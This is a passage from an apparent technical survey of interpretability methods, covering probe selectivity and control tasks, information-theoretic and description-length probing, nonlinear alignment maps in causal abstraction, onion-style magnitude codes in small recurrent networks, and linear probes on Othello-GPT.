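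Nonlinear probes did clearly better on a second task, which was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which is linear in the activation of each of the two words. When Hewitt and Liang chose each probe's settings with selectivity in mind, the gap shrank from 4.9 points to 1.8. The nonlinear probe was still 6.7 points better on the control task, so memorization could account for the remaining 1.8 points. Small hidden layers and penalties on large weights reliably helped restrain the probes, but dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not.

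Accuracy on a control task's random tags depends on how easily a probe can identify the word, which varies from layer to layer. Hewitt and Liang partly recognised this weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) developed the criticism further, using a method that gets labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels.

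One remedy is to match the control to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations, saved while a model reasons in text, lead to success when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

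A nonlinear probe can have high selectivity even when it does the last step of computing the property itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which is too generous for nonlinear probes. Suppose a model stores whether the subject of a sentence is plural and whether the verb is plural, but never compares the two. A probe with a handful of hidden units can compare them and output whether the subject and verb agree. Its selectivity would still be high, because it is far too small to memorise random tags for thousands of words, which is what a control task tests.

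### Information that is always there

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the search for a suitably weak probe. They proposed that probing should estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average error on new data, also in bits, can never fall below it. Subtracting that error from H(T) therefore gives a minimum for the information the representation carries about the label. For a balanced yes/no label, H(T) is 1 bit, so a nonlinear probe with an error of 0.2 bits shows that the representation carries at least 0.8 bits. A linear probe at chance has an error of 1 bit, which gives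 a minimum of 0. A more accurate probe always gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues advise using the best one available, however complex. They see no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

If any nonlinear decoder is allowed, a nonlinear probe's success only confirms something nobody doubted. A language model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much. They would then "encode" every property that anyone could work out from the text, such as whether the sentence has a prime number of letters, and no experiment could show otherwise. The same would be true of an untrained network with random weights.

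Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves, and called for a definition of how easy a property is to extract. They also proposed a comparison whose result isn't known in advance, in which they degraded the representation, for example by replacing each activation with a fixed vector for the word, and measured how much information about the label was lost. For the language model BERT, they found a gain over such a baseline on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. On grammatical dependencies, BERT had at most 12% more information than the baseline. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to choose a probe, which would mean the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

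### Counting the bits it takes to learn

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured how easily a probe can extract labels from activations by counting the bits needed to send those labels. Suppose two people both have the activations for 1,000 examples, but only one has the yes/no labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without a useful probe, this takes 1,000 bits. If a probe can predict the labels, the sender needs to send only a description of the probe and corrections for its errors.

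*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two ways of computing the total. The variational method adds the probe's prediction loss to a penalty for how far its parameters move from a prior guess. The online method has the probe predict each label after training on the earlier ones, and adds up the number of bits needed to encode each correct label given the prediction.

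Suppose that a linear probe never gets beyond chance on 1,000 binary labels, so its code is 1,000 bits long. One nonlinear probe is at chance for the first 200 labels and then needs only 0.1 bits for each of the remaining 800, for a total of 200 + 80 = 280 bits. Another reaches the same final accuracy but is at chance for the first 900 labels, for a total of 900 + 10 = 910 bits. Final accuracy doesn't distinguish the two nonlinear probes, but description length shows that the first found a strong regularity while the second barely improved on sending the labels directly.

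Someone who claims that a model encodes a feature nonlinearly can use this to make a falsifiable prediction that the nonlinear probe's code will be shorter than the linear probe's, and shorter than the same nonlinear probe achieves on an untrained network. The subject–verb example is still a problem because comparing two clean yes/no features is a simple rule. A nonlinear probe would learn it quickly and have a short code, whether or not the model ever makes the comparison.

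In recent comparisons on language models, such as those in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* and *PoolBench*, nonlinear probes have often done no better than linear ones. A stronger nonlinear probe might have done better, but by Pimentel's argument a strong enough probe with enough data would succeed on any property of the text.

### Alignment maps

Interventions test whether the model's output depends on the supposed code. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that even these tests don't solve the problem if the experimenter may use any nonlinear decoder.

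An alignment map is a function that translates a layer's activation into a new list of numbers of the same length. Some of the new numbers stand for the variables of a proposed algorithm. The function must be reversible, so that each activation has exactly one translation and vice versa. To intervene, a researcher replaces the numbers that stand for one variable, translates the result back and lets the network finish its run. In the AND network, the alignment map was the 20-degree rotation. DAS searches only among rigid changes of axes like this one, but the general definition of causal abstraction doesn't have that restriction.

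Sutter and colleagues prove that without a limit, the test is too easy to pass. Their Theorem 1 has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer.
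- The network is deep and wide enough to assign each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The paper also proves that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random and arithmetic is exact.

A case with four inputs shows how the proof works. Suppose the alignment map translates the activation for input 1 into the pair (1, 1), the activation for input 2 into (2, 2), and so on. The first number stands for the algorithm's variable and the second is the spare. Swapping the first number from source input 3 into base input 1 gives (3, 1), a pair that no ordinary input produces. The map must translate this pair back into some activation, but which one is not yet fixed. From the pair, whoever builds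 the map can tell that the source was 3 and the base was 1, work out the algorithm's answer, and choose an unused activation that makes the network give that answer. The builder can do the same for all twelve mixed pairs. The four unmixed pairs come out right because the network already solves the task, so all sixteen swaps succeed and the IIA is 100%.

The construction also works for a countably infinite set of inputs, because there are enough real numbers to give every input its own value in each coordinate. The map is in effect a lookup table. It contains no information about how the network computes its answer, and matching a different algorithm for the same task only requires changing the entries. By the theorem, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, so perfect IIA with an unrestricted map is not evidence for one algorithm over another.

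### Finding algorithms in random networks

An existence theorem may not matter in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of different strengths. The identity map leaves the activation's units unchanged, so the only search is for the best units to swap. The orthogonal map, the kind DAS uses, can rotate or reflect the axes. The strongest was a reversible network (RevNet), a neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output.

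Their first task was the equality task with two pairs of items, on which DAS had earlier scored 100%. Each item was a block of numbers, and the networks had three layers of 16 units. With orthogonal maps, the IIA for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell sharply in the third layer, suggesting that the information was harder to reach there. With a RevNet, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. But the most complex maps also exceeded 80% on the first layer of randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing about equality, so the RevNet result alone is not strong evidence of a nonlinear code in the third layer.

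Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use known algorithms. The task was to answer "true" if (a and b) or (b and c), where each letter stands for an equality between two blocks. One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c" separately, then checks whether either is true. Another computes "b" and "a or c" separately, then checks whether both are true. The two give the same answer on every input. One network was trained to use the first algorithm at its second layer, and another to use the second. With the orthogonal map, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly at that layer, but matched the other algorithm with an IIA of only about 0.75 for one network and 0.65 for the other. With a RevNet, both networks matched both algorithms almost perfectly, so the test no longer showed which algorithm each network had been trained to use.

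The next experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. After a sentence introducing Juana and Kristi, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names reappear in their original order or in reverse. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet RevNets matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes. With randomly initialised models, the IIA was close to 100%.

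The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task, but its construction suggests how they could pass. If nothing is swapped, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the map cannot correct the model's ordinary answers. A swap between two different sentences creates a mixed list of numbers, and training can adjust the map so that it turns this list into an activation that produces the right name, which puts the knowledge of the task in the map.

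### What the powerful maps could not do

The results are less bleak than the theorem, because the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. It does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

One algorithm copies the first of the four blocks into a variable and does everything else in one final step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, about chance, with every map. The activations did contain the necessary information, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activation. A RevNet trained on only 1,000 examples could memorize them, reaching an IIA above 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it lacked the capacity to do so and could not exceed 55% even on its training data.

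The distances between activations suggest why. In the raw inputs, the closest pair that agreed on both equalities was about half as far apart as the closest pair that did not. By the third layer of the trained network, the closest agreeing pair was about 1/45 as far apart as the closest disagreeing pair. The network had mapped inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to the answer to nearby activations, and a decoder has to separate them again to recover the first block. Moving activations closer together doesn't affect a strict information measure, but it does affect a decoder of limited size.

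The map complexity needed also changed with training. The largest Pythia model began to learn the name task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet map had near-perfect IIA from the model's random initialization to the end of training. Maps with one or two layers reached near-perfect IIA only as training advanced, and the orthogonal map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as support for a linear code, but admit that they cannot justify the inference formally. The orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even this map may have learned part of the task.

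The most useful result is in an appendix, where Sutter and colleagues repeated the main experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names in the training and test data. In the original version, the two sets had shared names but no sentences. With new names, the researchers could no longer find a map that worked on the test data for the untrained model. For the trained model, a RevNet was still perfect and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which testing on new sentences alone had not done. Control tasks exposed the same weakness of reusing words across training and test data in 2019, when probes could memorise words that recurred across sentences.

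Failing to find a map is not conclusive either. In one of five further training runs, the model learned the task, but the researchers found no alignment even with a RevNet. They suspect they trained the map poorly.

### Which maps to admit

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the problem to an older one in philosophy. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others suggested that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states preserves the transitions between them. Critics replied that this condition was far too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers answered in the 1990s by requiring the system's parts and their causal relations to match those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that lax rules about mappings may allow too many claims about representation. They argue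 that such questions are best approached through generalisation and prediction.

One of their examples shows how much even a tiny nonlinear map can change. A circuit for the equality task computes the first and second equalities, then compares them. Another circuit computes the first equality and, separately, the final answer, then outputs the answer, so its stored value of the first equality has no effect on the output. But a reversible map translates the second circuit's values into the first's. It keeps the first equality and replaces the final answer with whether the first equality and the answer are the same, which always equals the second equality.

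Suppose both equalities hold, so that the second circuit stores 1 and 1, which translates to 1 and 1. Setting the first equality to 0 in the translation gives 0 and 1. Translating back gives 0 and 0, and the output flips from "yes" to "no", as it would in the first circuit. Setting the stored first equality to 0 directly would not have changed the output, which flips only because the map also changes the stored answer. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes, exact agreement under interventions does not show where the lower-level system represents each variable.

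Allowing only linear maps would exclude this translation, and there is some theoretical support for doing so. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two minimal networks solve the same hard tasks, a linear map relates them, at least for two common kinds of unit. But this result is about maps between networks, and it doesn't follow that a linear map relates a network to a human concept.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how linear maps can also mislead, by combining a direction that carries information with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the verb. A second coordinate is −1 for a singular subject, which leads to "is", and 1 for a plural one, which leads to "are". "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). Replacing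 the component of "the man" along the diagonal halfway between the two axes with that of "the woman" adds 2 to both coordinates. The result is (0, 1), and the verb changes to "are". Gender then appears to control the number of the verb, although the model never uses gender for that purpose.

The paper reports that DAS finds such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition when it uses linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the model. Linear maps can therefore mislead too, although more flexible maps can go wrong in more ways. A high IIA needs further checks with either kind of map.

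### Controls that let the claim fail

The experiments on Pythia indicate how to check a claim that a model encodes a concept nonlinearly at a given layer. If the evidence is a nonlinear probe or alignment map, the same decoder, trained on the same amount of data, should do clearly worse on an untrained network with the same architecture. The original result on names fails this test, since trained and untrained models both reached near-perfect IIA. The test is demanding because an untrained network's activations preserve the input, so a decoder can usually compute from them whatever it could compute from the input alone.

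The test inputs should also be new in whatever feature a lookup table could memorize, which means new names for the name task and new words for parts of speech. The claim about the trained Pythia model passed this test, but a claim about the untrained one would not have.

Researchers also need to choose the decoder's size, the number of swapped coordinates and the amount of training data before seeing the results. Someone who kept adding layers to the RevNet until it succeeded would have found the name algorithm in a random network. Testing the same decoder on a rival algorithm that gives the same answers also helps. If both algorithms fit equally well, as they did in the networks with known algorithms, the decoder is too flexible to show that the network uses either one.

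These controls can reject a code that the network really uses, if the code is too complex for the chosen decoder or works differently for each name. A failure therefore counts only against the claim that a decoder of that size can find a code that carries over to new inputs. A defender can propose a larger decoder, but it has to be tested again against the untrained network and on new inputs, and larger decoders have a harder time beating the untrained baseline.

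Specifying the shape of the code limits the decoder to far fewer parameters. To read the two-ring code from an activation of 512 numbers, a decoder needs about 1,000 parameters for the plane, two for the centre and one for the radius that separates the rings. It has no parameters left to store a table of names, and it will fail if the activations do not form rings.

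## Sequence storage by magnitude in small recurrent networks

The two-ring code is invented, but researchers have found an equally specific nonlinear code in real networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that can repeat a list of symbols even though a linear probe almost never recovers the list from their activations. They traced the probe's failure to a code in which the size of a symbol's vector marks its place in the list. They call this an onion representation because the networks read the list by peeling off one layer at a time.

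### Nine tokens through one vector

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a single activation, called its state, from each step to the next. In the repeat task, the network reads one to nine tokens, each chosen at random from 30 symbols, followed by a marker. It must then output the same tokens in the same order. The network can't access earlier inputs, so its state must contain the whole sequence when the marker arrives.

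This makes the task unusually good for testing explanations of failed probes. A network that repeats the list correctly must have stored it in the state, so a probe can't have failed because the information is absent. Researchers who probe a language model for deception can't rule that out.

Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network that updates each number in its state by the rule

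new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate

The network computes both the candidate and the gate, z, from the current token and the old state. The gate lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value the candidate replaces. The researchers trained networks of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units, on a million random sequences and tested them on 5,000 new ones. The 48-unit networks repeated 95% of the test sequences without a mistake, the 64-unit networks 97%, and the larger ones nearly all. While repeating a sequence, each network received its own previous output as its next input, and this feedback was essential to the onion code.

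### Separate subspaces for tokens or pairs

The first hypothesis, which followed the LRH, was that the state stores each token in a linear subspace specific to its position in the list. To test it, Csordás and colleagues used a variant of DAS that also learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. The method could assign more coordinates to the early positions, which every list uses, than to the later ones, and it could leave some coordinates unassigned.

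Suppose the target output is "b d a c". The base input has the right tokens in the second and fourth places and random ones elsewhere, as in "x d y c". The source input has the right tokens in the first and third places, as in "b q a r". If the hypothesis is correct, copying the subspaces for the first and third places from the source state into the base state should make the network output "b d a c". The swap worked well in networks with 512 or 1,024 units but failed in the smaller ones.

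The second hypothesis was that the state stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as "b, d" and "d, a". A network that receives its own output as input can use these pairs to repeat a list. After producing "d", it can find a stored pair that begins with "d" and output the second member. Pairs can't be the whole mechanism, because the networks can repeat lists such as "a b a c", in which two different pairs begin with "a". Swapping pairs worked in networks with 256 or more units, about half the time at 128 units, and almost never at 48 or 64.

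The table gives the share of trials in which each intervention produced the predicted output, averaged over five training runs. The last row is for the third hypothesis, the onion code.

| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap a subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
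| Change a token by magnitude (onion) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The first and last rows are not directly comparable, because the token swap changed about half the places in a list at once, while the onion intervention changed only one, which is easier. The pair swap also changed one token at a time, so the fairest comparison at 64 units is between 0.01 for pairs and 0.87 for the onion code. Csordás and colleagues argue that the pair swap must succeed wherever the token swap does, so the 0.01 counts against both linear hypotheses.

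To check whether DAS works on networks this small, the researchers trained 64-unit networks that received only a blank token at each output step, with no feedback. The pair swap worked 95% of the time in those networks.

### Gates that close together

After rejecting both linear hypotheses for the smallest networks, the researchers examined the gates. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units shut sharply at different times. A gate at 1 completely replaces the unit's old value and a gate at 0 preserves it, so a unit whose gate stays open through the third token and then shuts keeps that token and is unaffected by later ones. Groups of such units give each position in the sequence its own subspace.

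In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and at the same time. Suppose the gates are at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first three tokens, and each token's candidate is a fixed vector. The first token enters the state with a weight of 0.8, which the next two updates reduce to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50. The second token ends with a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the third with 0.10. The state is a sum of three token vectors whose weights get smaller from first to last. The third hypothesis was that the network uses these weights to store the order of the tokens.

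### Peeling three tokens by hand

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model to show that storing a sequence by magnitude can work. It multiplies the first token's vector by 1, the second's by 0.4, the third's by 0.4² = 0.16, and so on, and adds the results. To repeat the sequence, it outputs the token that dominates the sum, subtracts that token's vector at the matching scale, and does the same with what is left. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

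With three symbols, A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), we can store the list "B A B" as

1 × B + 0.4 × A + 0.16 × B = (0.4, 1.16, 0)

The list is then read in three steps:

1. The largest number is 1.16, in B's position, so the model outputs B and subtracts 1 × B. This leaves (0.4, 0.16, 0).
2. The largest number is now 0.4, so the model outputs A and subtracts 0.4 × A. This leaves (0, 0.16, 0).
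3. Only B remains, so the model outputs B.

The second B did no harm, although both copies had added to the same number.

The method fails if later tokens can add up to more than the one the model is trying to read. The worst case is a list in which all the later tokens are the same. If each scale is γ times the one before, their combined weight, relative to the current token, is

γ + γ² + γ³ + … < γ / (1 − γ)

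The right-hand side is less than 1 whenever γ is below 0.5, so any such γ works for a list of any length. With γ = 0.4, the later tokens together have at most 0.67 times the weight of the current one. With γ = 0.6, the list "A B B B" gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.18, so the model would wrongly begin with B.

### Why a linear probe can't read the second token

Two symbols and lists of two tokens are enough to show where a linear probe fails. With A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the four possible lists give these states:

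| List | State |
|---|---|
| A A | (1.4, 0) |
| A B | (1, 0.4) |
| B A | (0.4, 1) |
| B B | (0, 1.4) |

The two numbers always add up to 1.4, so the four states lie on a straight line. A linear probe can read the first token by checking whether the first number is above 0.7. But the second token alternates A, B, A, B along the line, so no threshold can separate the A's from the B's until the first token is known, as with the two features that shared a single unit. Subtracting the first token makes this separation possible, which is why the network has to read the list in order.

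The subspace swaps have the same problem, because the four states differ only along one direction and swapping that direction exchanges both tokens at once.

In Anthropic's 2024 note, Olah set out two conditions for linearity, addition and scaling. The toy code satisfies addition because its state is a sum of one vector per token. It fails scaling because multiplying 0.4 × A by 2.5 should give a stronger version of "A in second place", but instead gives "A in first place".

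The code is therefore less nonlinear than the paper's title suggests. We can treat "A in first place" and "A in second place" as two yes/no features, with the vectors A and 0.4 × A. The state is the sum of the vectors for the features present, which is all that Garg and colleagues require for linear representation. But the second token isn't linearly accessible, because no weighted sum recovers it. The onion code is a counterexample to the strong LRH if that hypothesis requires each feature to have its own direction, because "A in first place" and "A in second place" share one, but it is consistent with the idea that networks combine features by adding vectors.

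### Changing one token in a trained network

The toy model shows only that an onion code is possible. To test whether trained GRUs use one, Csordás and colleagues changed one token in the stored list and let the network output the result. To replace the token at place j, they computed

new state = old state + sⱼ × (E[new token] − E[old token])

where E is a table with one learned vector for each of the 30 symbols. The scale for place j is

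sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

The term gγʲ grows or shrinks exponentially with the place j, βj changes by equal steps, and b is constant. In the toy model, g is 2.5, γ is 0.4, and β and b are zero, so the scales are 1, 0.4 and 0.16. To change "B A B" into "B C B", we add 0.4 × (C − A) to the state for "B A B", (0.4, 1.16, 0), and get (0, 1.16, 0.4). Peeling this new state gives B, then C, then B.

The researchers trained E, g, γ, β and b while leaving the GRU itself unchanged. The 64-unit networks output the altered list correctly 87% of the time, fairly close to the best possible result, since they repeat unaltered lists correctly 97% of the time.

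The formula is much less flexible than the nonlinear alignment maps that found algorithms in random networks. It uses the same 30 vectors at all nine places, so at 64 units it has 2,176 parameters. A separate vector for every symbol at every place would take 17,280. The formula's only inputs are the place, the old token and the new token. Without the other tokens in the list, it cannot work out the rest of the output, so the network has to supply that from its state.

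As a control, the researchers fixed both γ and β at 1, and accuracy dropped to 21%. The scale still changes with position under this control, because the formula becomes sⱼ = g + b + j, which increases by 1 at each place. Depending on the learned values of g and b, its absolute value could rise in equal steps, fall in equal steps or stay almost flat. None of these patterns was enough, which suggests that the intervention needs a scale that decays at a learned rate.

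The intervention can change the direction of a token's vector as well as its magnitude. Each unit has its own g, γ, β and b, so the vector's components can shrink at different rates. For example, if a vector is (1, 1) at the first place and its components are multiplied by 0.4 and 0.8 at each step, it becomes (0.16, 0.64) at the third place. Using a single scale for all units would test the simpler claim that only the magnitude changes.

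### Probes built for the code

Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to recover the list from the final state. The linear probe and a generic nonlinear network each predicted all the tokens at once. The onion probe predicted them one at a time. It used a small nonlinear classifier to identify the dominant token, subtracted a learned vector for that token at a learned scale, and repeated the process on the remainder. Two other probes were new GRUs trained to repeat the list from the final state, one with its own outputs as input and one without.

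The next table compares the 64-unit networks with networks of the same size trained without feedback. The scores are again averages over five runs.

| Test at 64 units | Network with feedback | Network without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Generic nonlinear probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| New GRU that sees its outputs | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| New GRU that does not | 0.25 | 0.98 |
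| Token swap | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Pair swap | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Onion intervention | 0.87 | 0.41 |

A random guess at one token would be right about 3% of the time, so the linear probe's 1% must be its accuracy on whole lists. A probe that recovered some of the tokens in every list would still score close to zero. In the toy model, for example, a linear probe can always read the first token.

For the networks with feedback, replacing the linear probe with a generic nonlinear one raised the score from 0.01 to 0.04. The onion probe reached 0.97. It also contains a nonlinear classifier, but it follows a specific procedure of reading the largest token and removing it. A generic network with enough units and data could presumably learn to do the same, but a researcher who knew only that the code might be nonlinear, and tried a standard nonlinear probe, would have found almost nothing.

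The onion probe's success is weaker evidence for an onion code than it looks, because the probe also scored 0.96 on the networks without feedback. In those networks, a linear probe could read most of the lists and the onion intervention mostly failed. The onion probe can evidently read more than one kind of code, so the case for an onion code at 64 units depends on the linear methods failing and both onion methods succeeding.

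### Whether the rescue was ad hoc

The onion hypothesis was the researchers' third attempt, and they arrived at it by inspecting the networks they were trying to explain. Anyone who keeps proposing codes will eventually find one that fits, so it matters what else the hypothesis predicted.

The onion hypothesis predicted results that the gate patterns alone did not guarantee. If the gates had closed gradually for some unrelated reason, there would have been no reason to expect one table of 30 vectors with a smooth set of scales to work at all nine places. Peeling also depends on feedback, since the network has to know which token it has just output before it can subtract it. Networks without feedback should therefore store their lists in another way, which linear methods might be able to read. The results at 64 units fit this prediction. Without feedback, the linear probe's score rose from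 0.01 to 0.89 and the pair swap's from 0.01 to 0.95, while the onion intervention's fell from 0.87 to 0.41. The paper does not record these as predictions made in advance, but they follow from the hypothesis and could easily have been wrong. By Lakatos's standard, this makes the onion hypothesis progressive.

The results in large networks are the main difficulty, because they make a successful onion intervention poor evidence for an onion code by itself. At 1,024 units, the onion intervention worked 94% of the time, even though the token swap worked every time and a linear probe recovered 99% of the lists. The onion intervention also worked 98% of the time on 1,024-unit networks without feedback, which Csordás and colleagues say cannot learn an onion code.

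The researchers' explanation is that all the networks open their gates at the start and close them in order as the list goes on. Because each unit has its own scale, the formula can approximate a large network's sharp gates by letting some units decay quickly and others slowly. This is plausible, and it makes the version with one scale for all units more important. If the 64-unit networks mark position by magnitude alone, that version should still work on them and do much worse on the large networks.

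The paper's explanation for why small networks use the onion code, that they lack room for a linear one, also needs qualifying. There are 30 × 9 = 270 combinations of symbol and place (the paper gives 300), far more than the 64 dimensions available, whereas an onion code needs only 30 directions. But a linear code does not need 270 perpendicular directions, because it can arrange the 30 symbols as points inside a subspace of a few dimensions. The 64-unit networks without feedback solved the task perfectly with a code that a linear probe could mostly read. Lack of room may make the onion code easier to learn, but it did not make a linear code impossible at 64 units. The shortage was more serious at 48 units, where networks without feedback struggled with the task and no intervention worked on more than 24% of trials.

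In the 256-unit networks, a linear probe recovered 89% of the lists. However, the token swap worked only 18% of the time, while the pair swap worked 97% of the time. The network seemed to rely on pairs, even though the probe could decode individual tokens. Someone who used only the probe would have wrongly concluded that the first hypothesis was correct.

### How far the code extends beyond these networks

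Csordás and colleagues are cautious about how common onion codes are. Only the smallest GRUs depended on them. The code suits a network that reads its memory in a fixed order, forwards or backwards. It would not suit most language tasks, which would require fetching the fifth token, for example, without first removing the four before it. The researchers suggest that large language models might still use onion codes, since these models also fit many features into relatively few dimensions, but did not test this.

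Numerical precision is another limit. In the toy model, the ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. The 16-bit number format common in AI training (bfloat16) rounds 1.0007 to 1, so the toy code would lose the ninth token whenever it was the same symbol as the first. The GRUs nevertheless learned onion codes easily in that format. The researchers suspect that the networks spread the information over several redundant units, which would be another difference from the toy model. They do not know how many tokens such a code can hold.

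A later paper by Braun attributes the finding to experiments with recurrent networks and "reduced-scale LLMs", but the original experiments used only GRUs. In a September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues still list the GRU as the only model with an onion representation.

Some transformers receive no explicit information about token order, yet learn tasks that depend on it. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) proposes that these models, too, could use the magnitude of activations to represent each token's position. With random initial weights, a transformer's attention layer roughly averages over all the tokens up to the current one. Averaging more independent vectors gives a shorter result, so activations shrink as the position increases. At position 4, for instance, the average is about half as long as at position 1.

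*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) measured how well these lengths put positions in order, with 1 as the best score. In untrained models, the lengths scored between 0.97 and 1.00 at every layer. Training weakened the signal, and the score at the sixth layer fell to 0.85 on an addition task and 0.83 on reversing a sequence. In most trained layers, the similarity between neighbouring activations was a better guide to position than length. This code is also simpler than an onion, because each activation's length marks only its own position and does not keep several tokens in order within one vector.

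*Order by Scale* describes the transformer encoding most similar to the onion code. It studied a small attention-only model that had to store an ordered pair of items in one vector. The model used a weighted sum in which the relative sizes of the two terms gave the order, so 0.7 × A + 0.3 × B might mean "A, B" and 0.3 × A + 0.7 × B might mean "B, A".

The paper contrasts this relative code with the absolute scales of an onion. Doubling the whole vector would not change which part of the pair is larger, but it would disrupt peeling. In the toy example, doubling the state for "B A B" gives (0.8, 2.32, 0). After the model reads B and subtracts 1 × B, (0.8, 1.32, 0) remains, so it reads B again instead of A. A relative code may suit transformers better because they usually rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them.

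*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned vectors, on the same toy transformer. In one SAE, the strength of one learned vector had a correlation of 0.81 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the other vectors, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling that vector made the model swap the order of its output in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of the cases where the vector was active. An analysis that recorded only whether the vector was active would have missed the order. *Order by Scale* leaves the search for such codes in full language models to future work.

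Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to learn about state-space models, a newer type of language model that also carries a fixed-size state from token to token. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on one such model, Mamba, and on the transformer Pythia, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text. It found nearly identical features for 99.98% of the representations in the middle layers. This makes it less likely that Mamba's code is radically different from Pythia's, but the study did not test whether the features' magnitudes store order. To look for an onion code in Mamba, researchers could give it lists to repeat, learn a vector for each symbol, and check whether adding the difference between two symbols' vectors at different scales changes the token at different positions in the list.

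## Othello boards: a failed probe repaired by relabelling

As with the small recurrent networks, a linear probe failed on a network trained on Othello games, and researchers concluded that the network's encoding was nonlinear. In 2023 another researcher relabelled the squares, and a linear probe on the same network was almost perfect.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so knowing who placed it is not enough to know its current colour.

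Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is only the list of squares played, such as "D3", without colours, flips or a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves.

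They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The nonlinear probes had one hidden layer. The table gives the range of error rates across the model's eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

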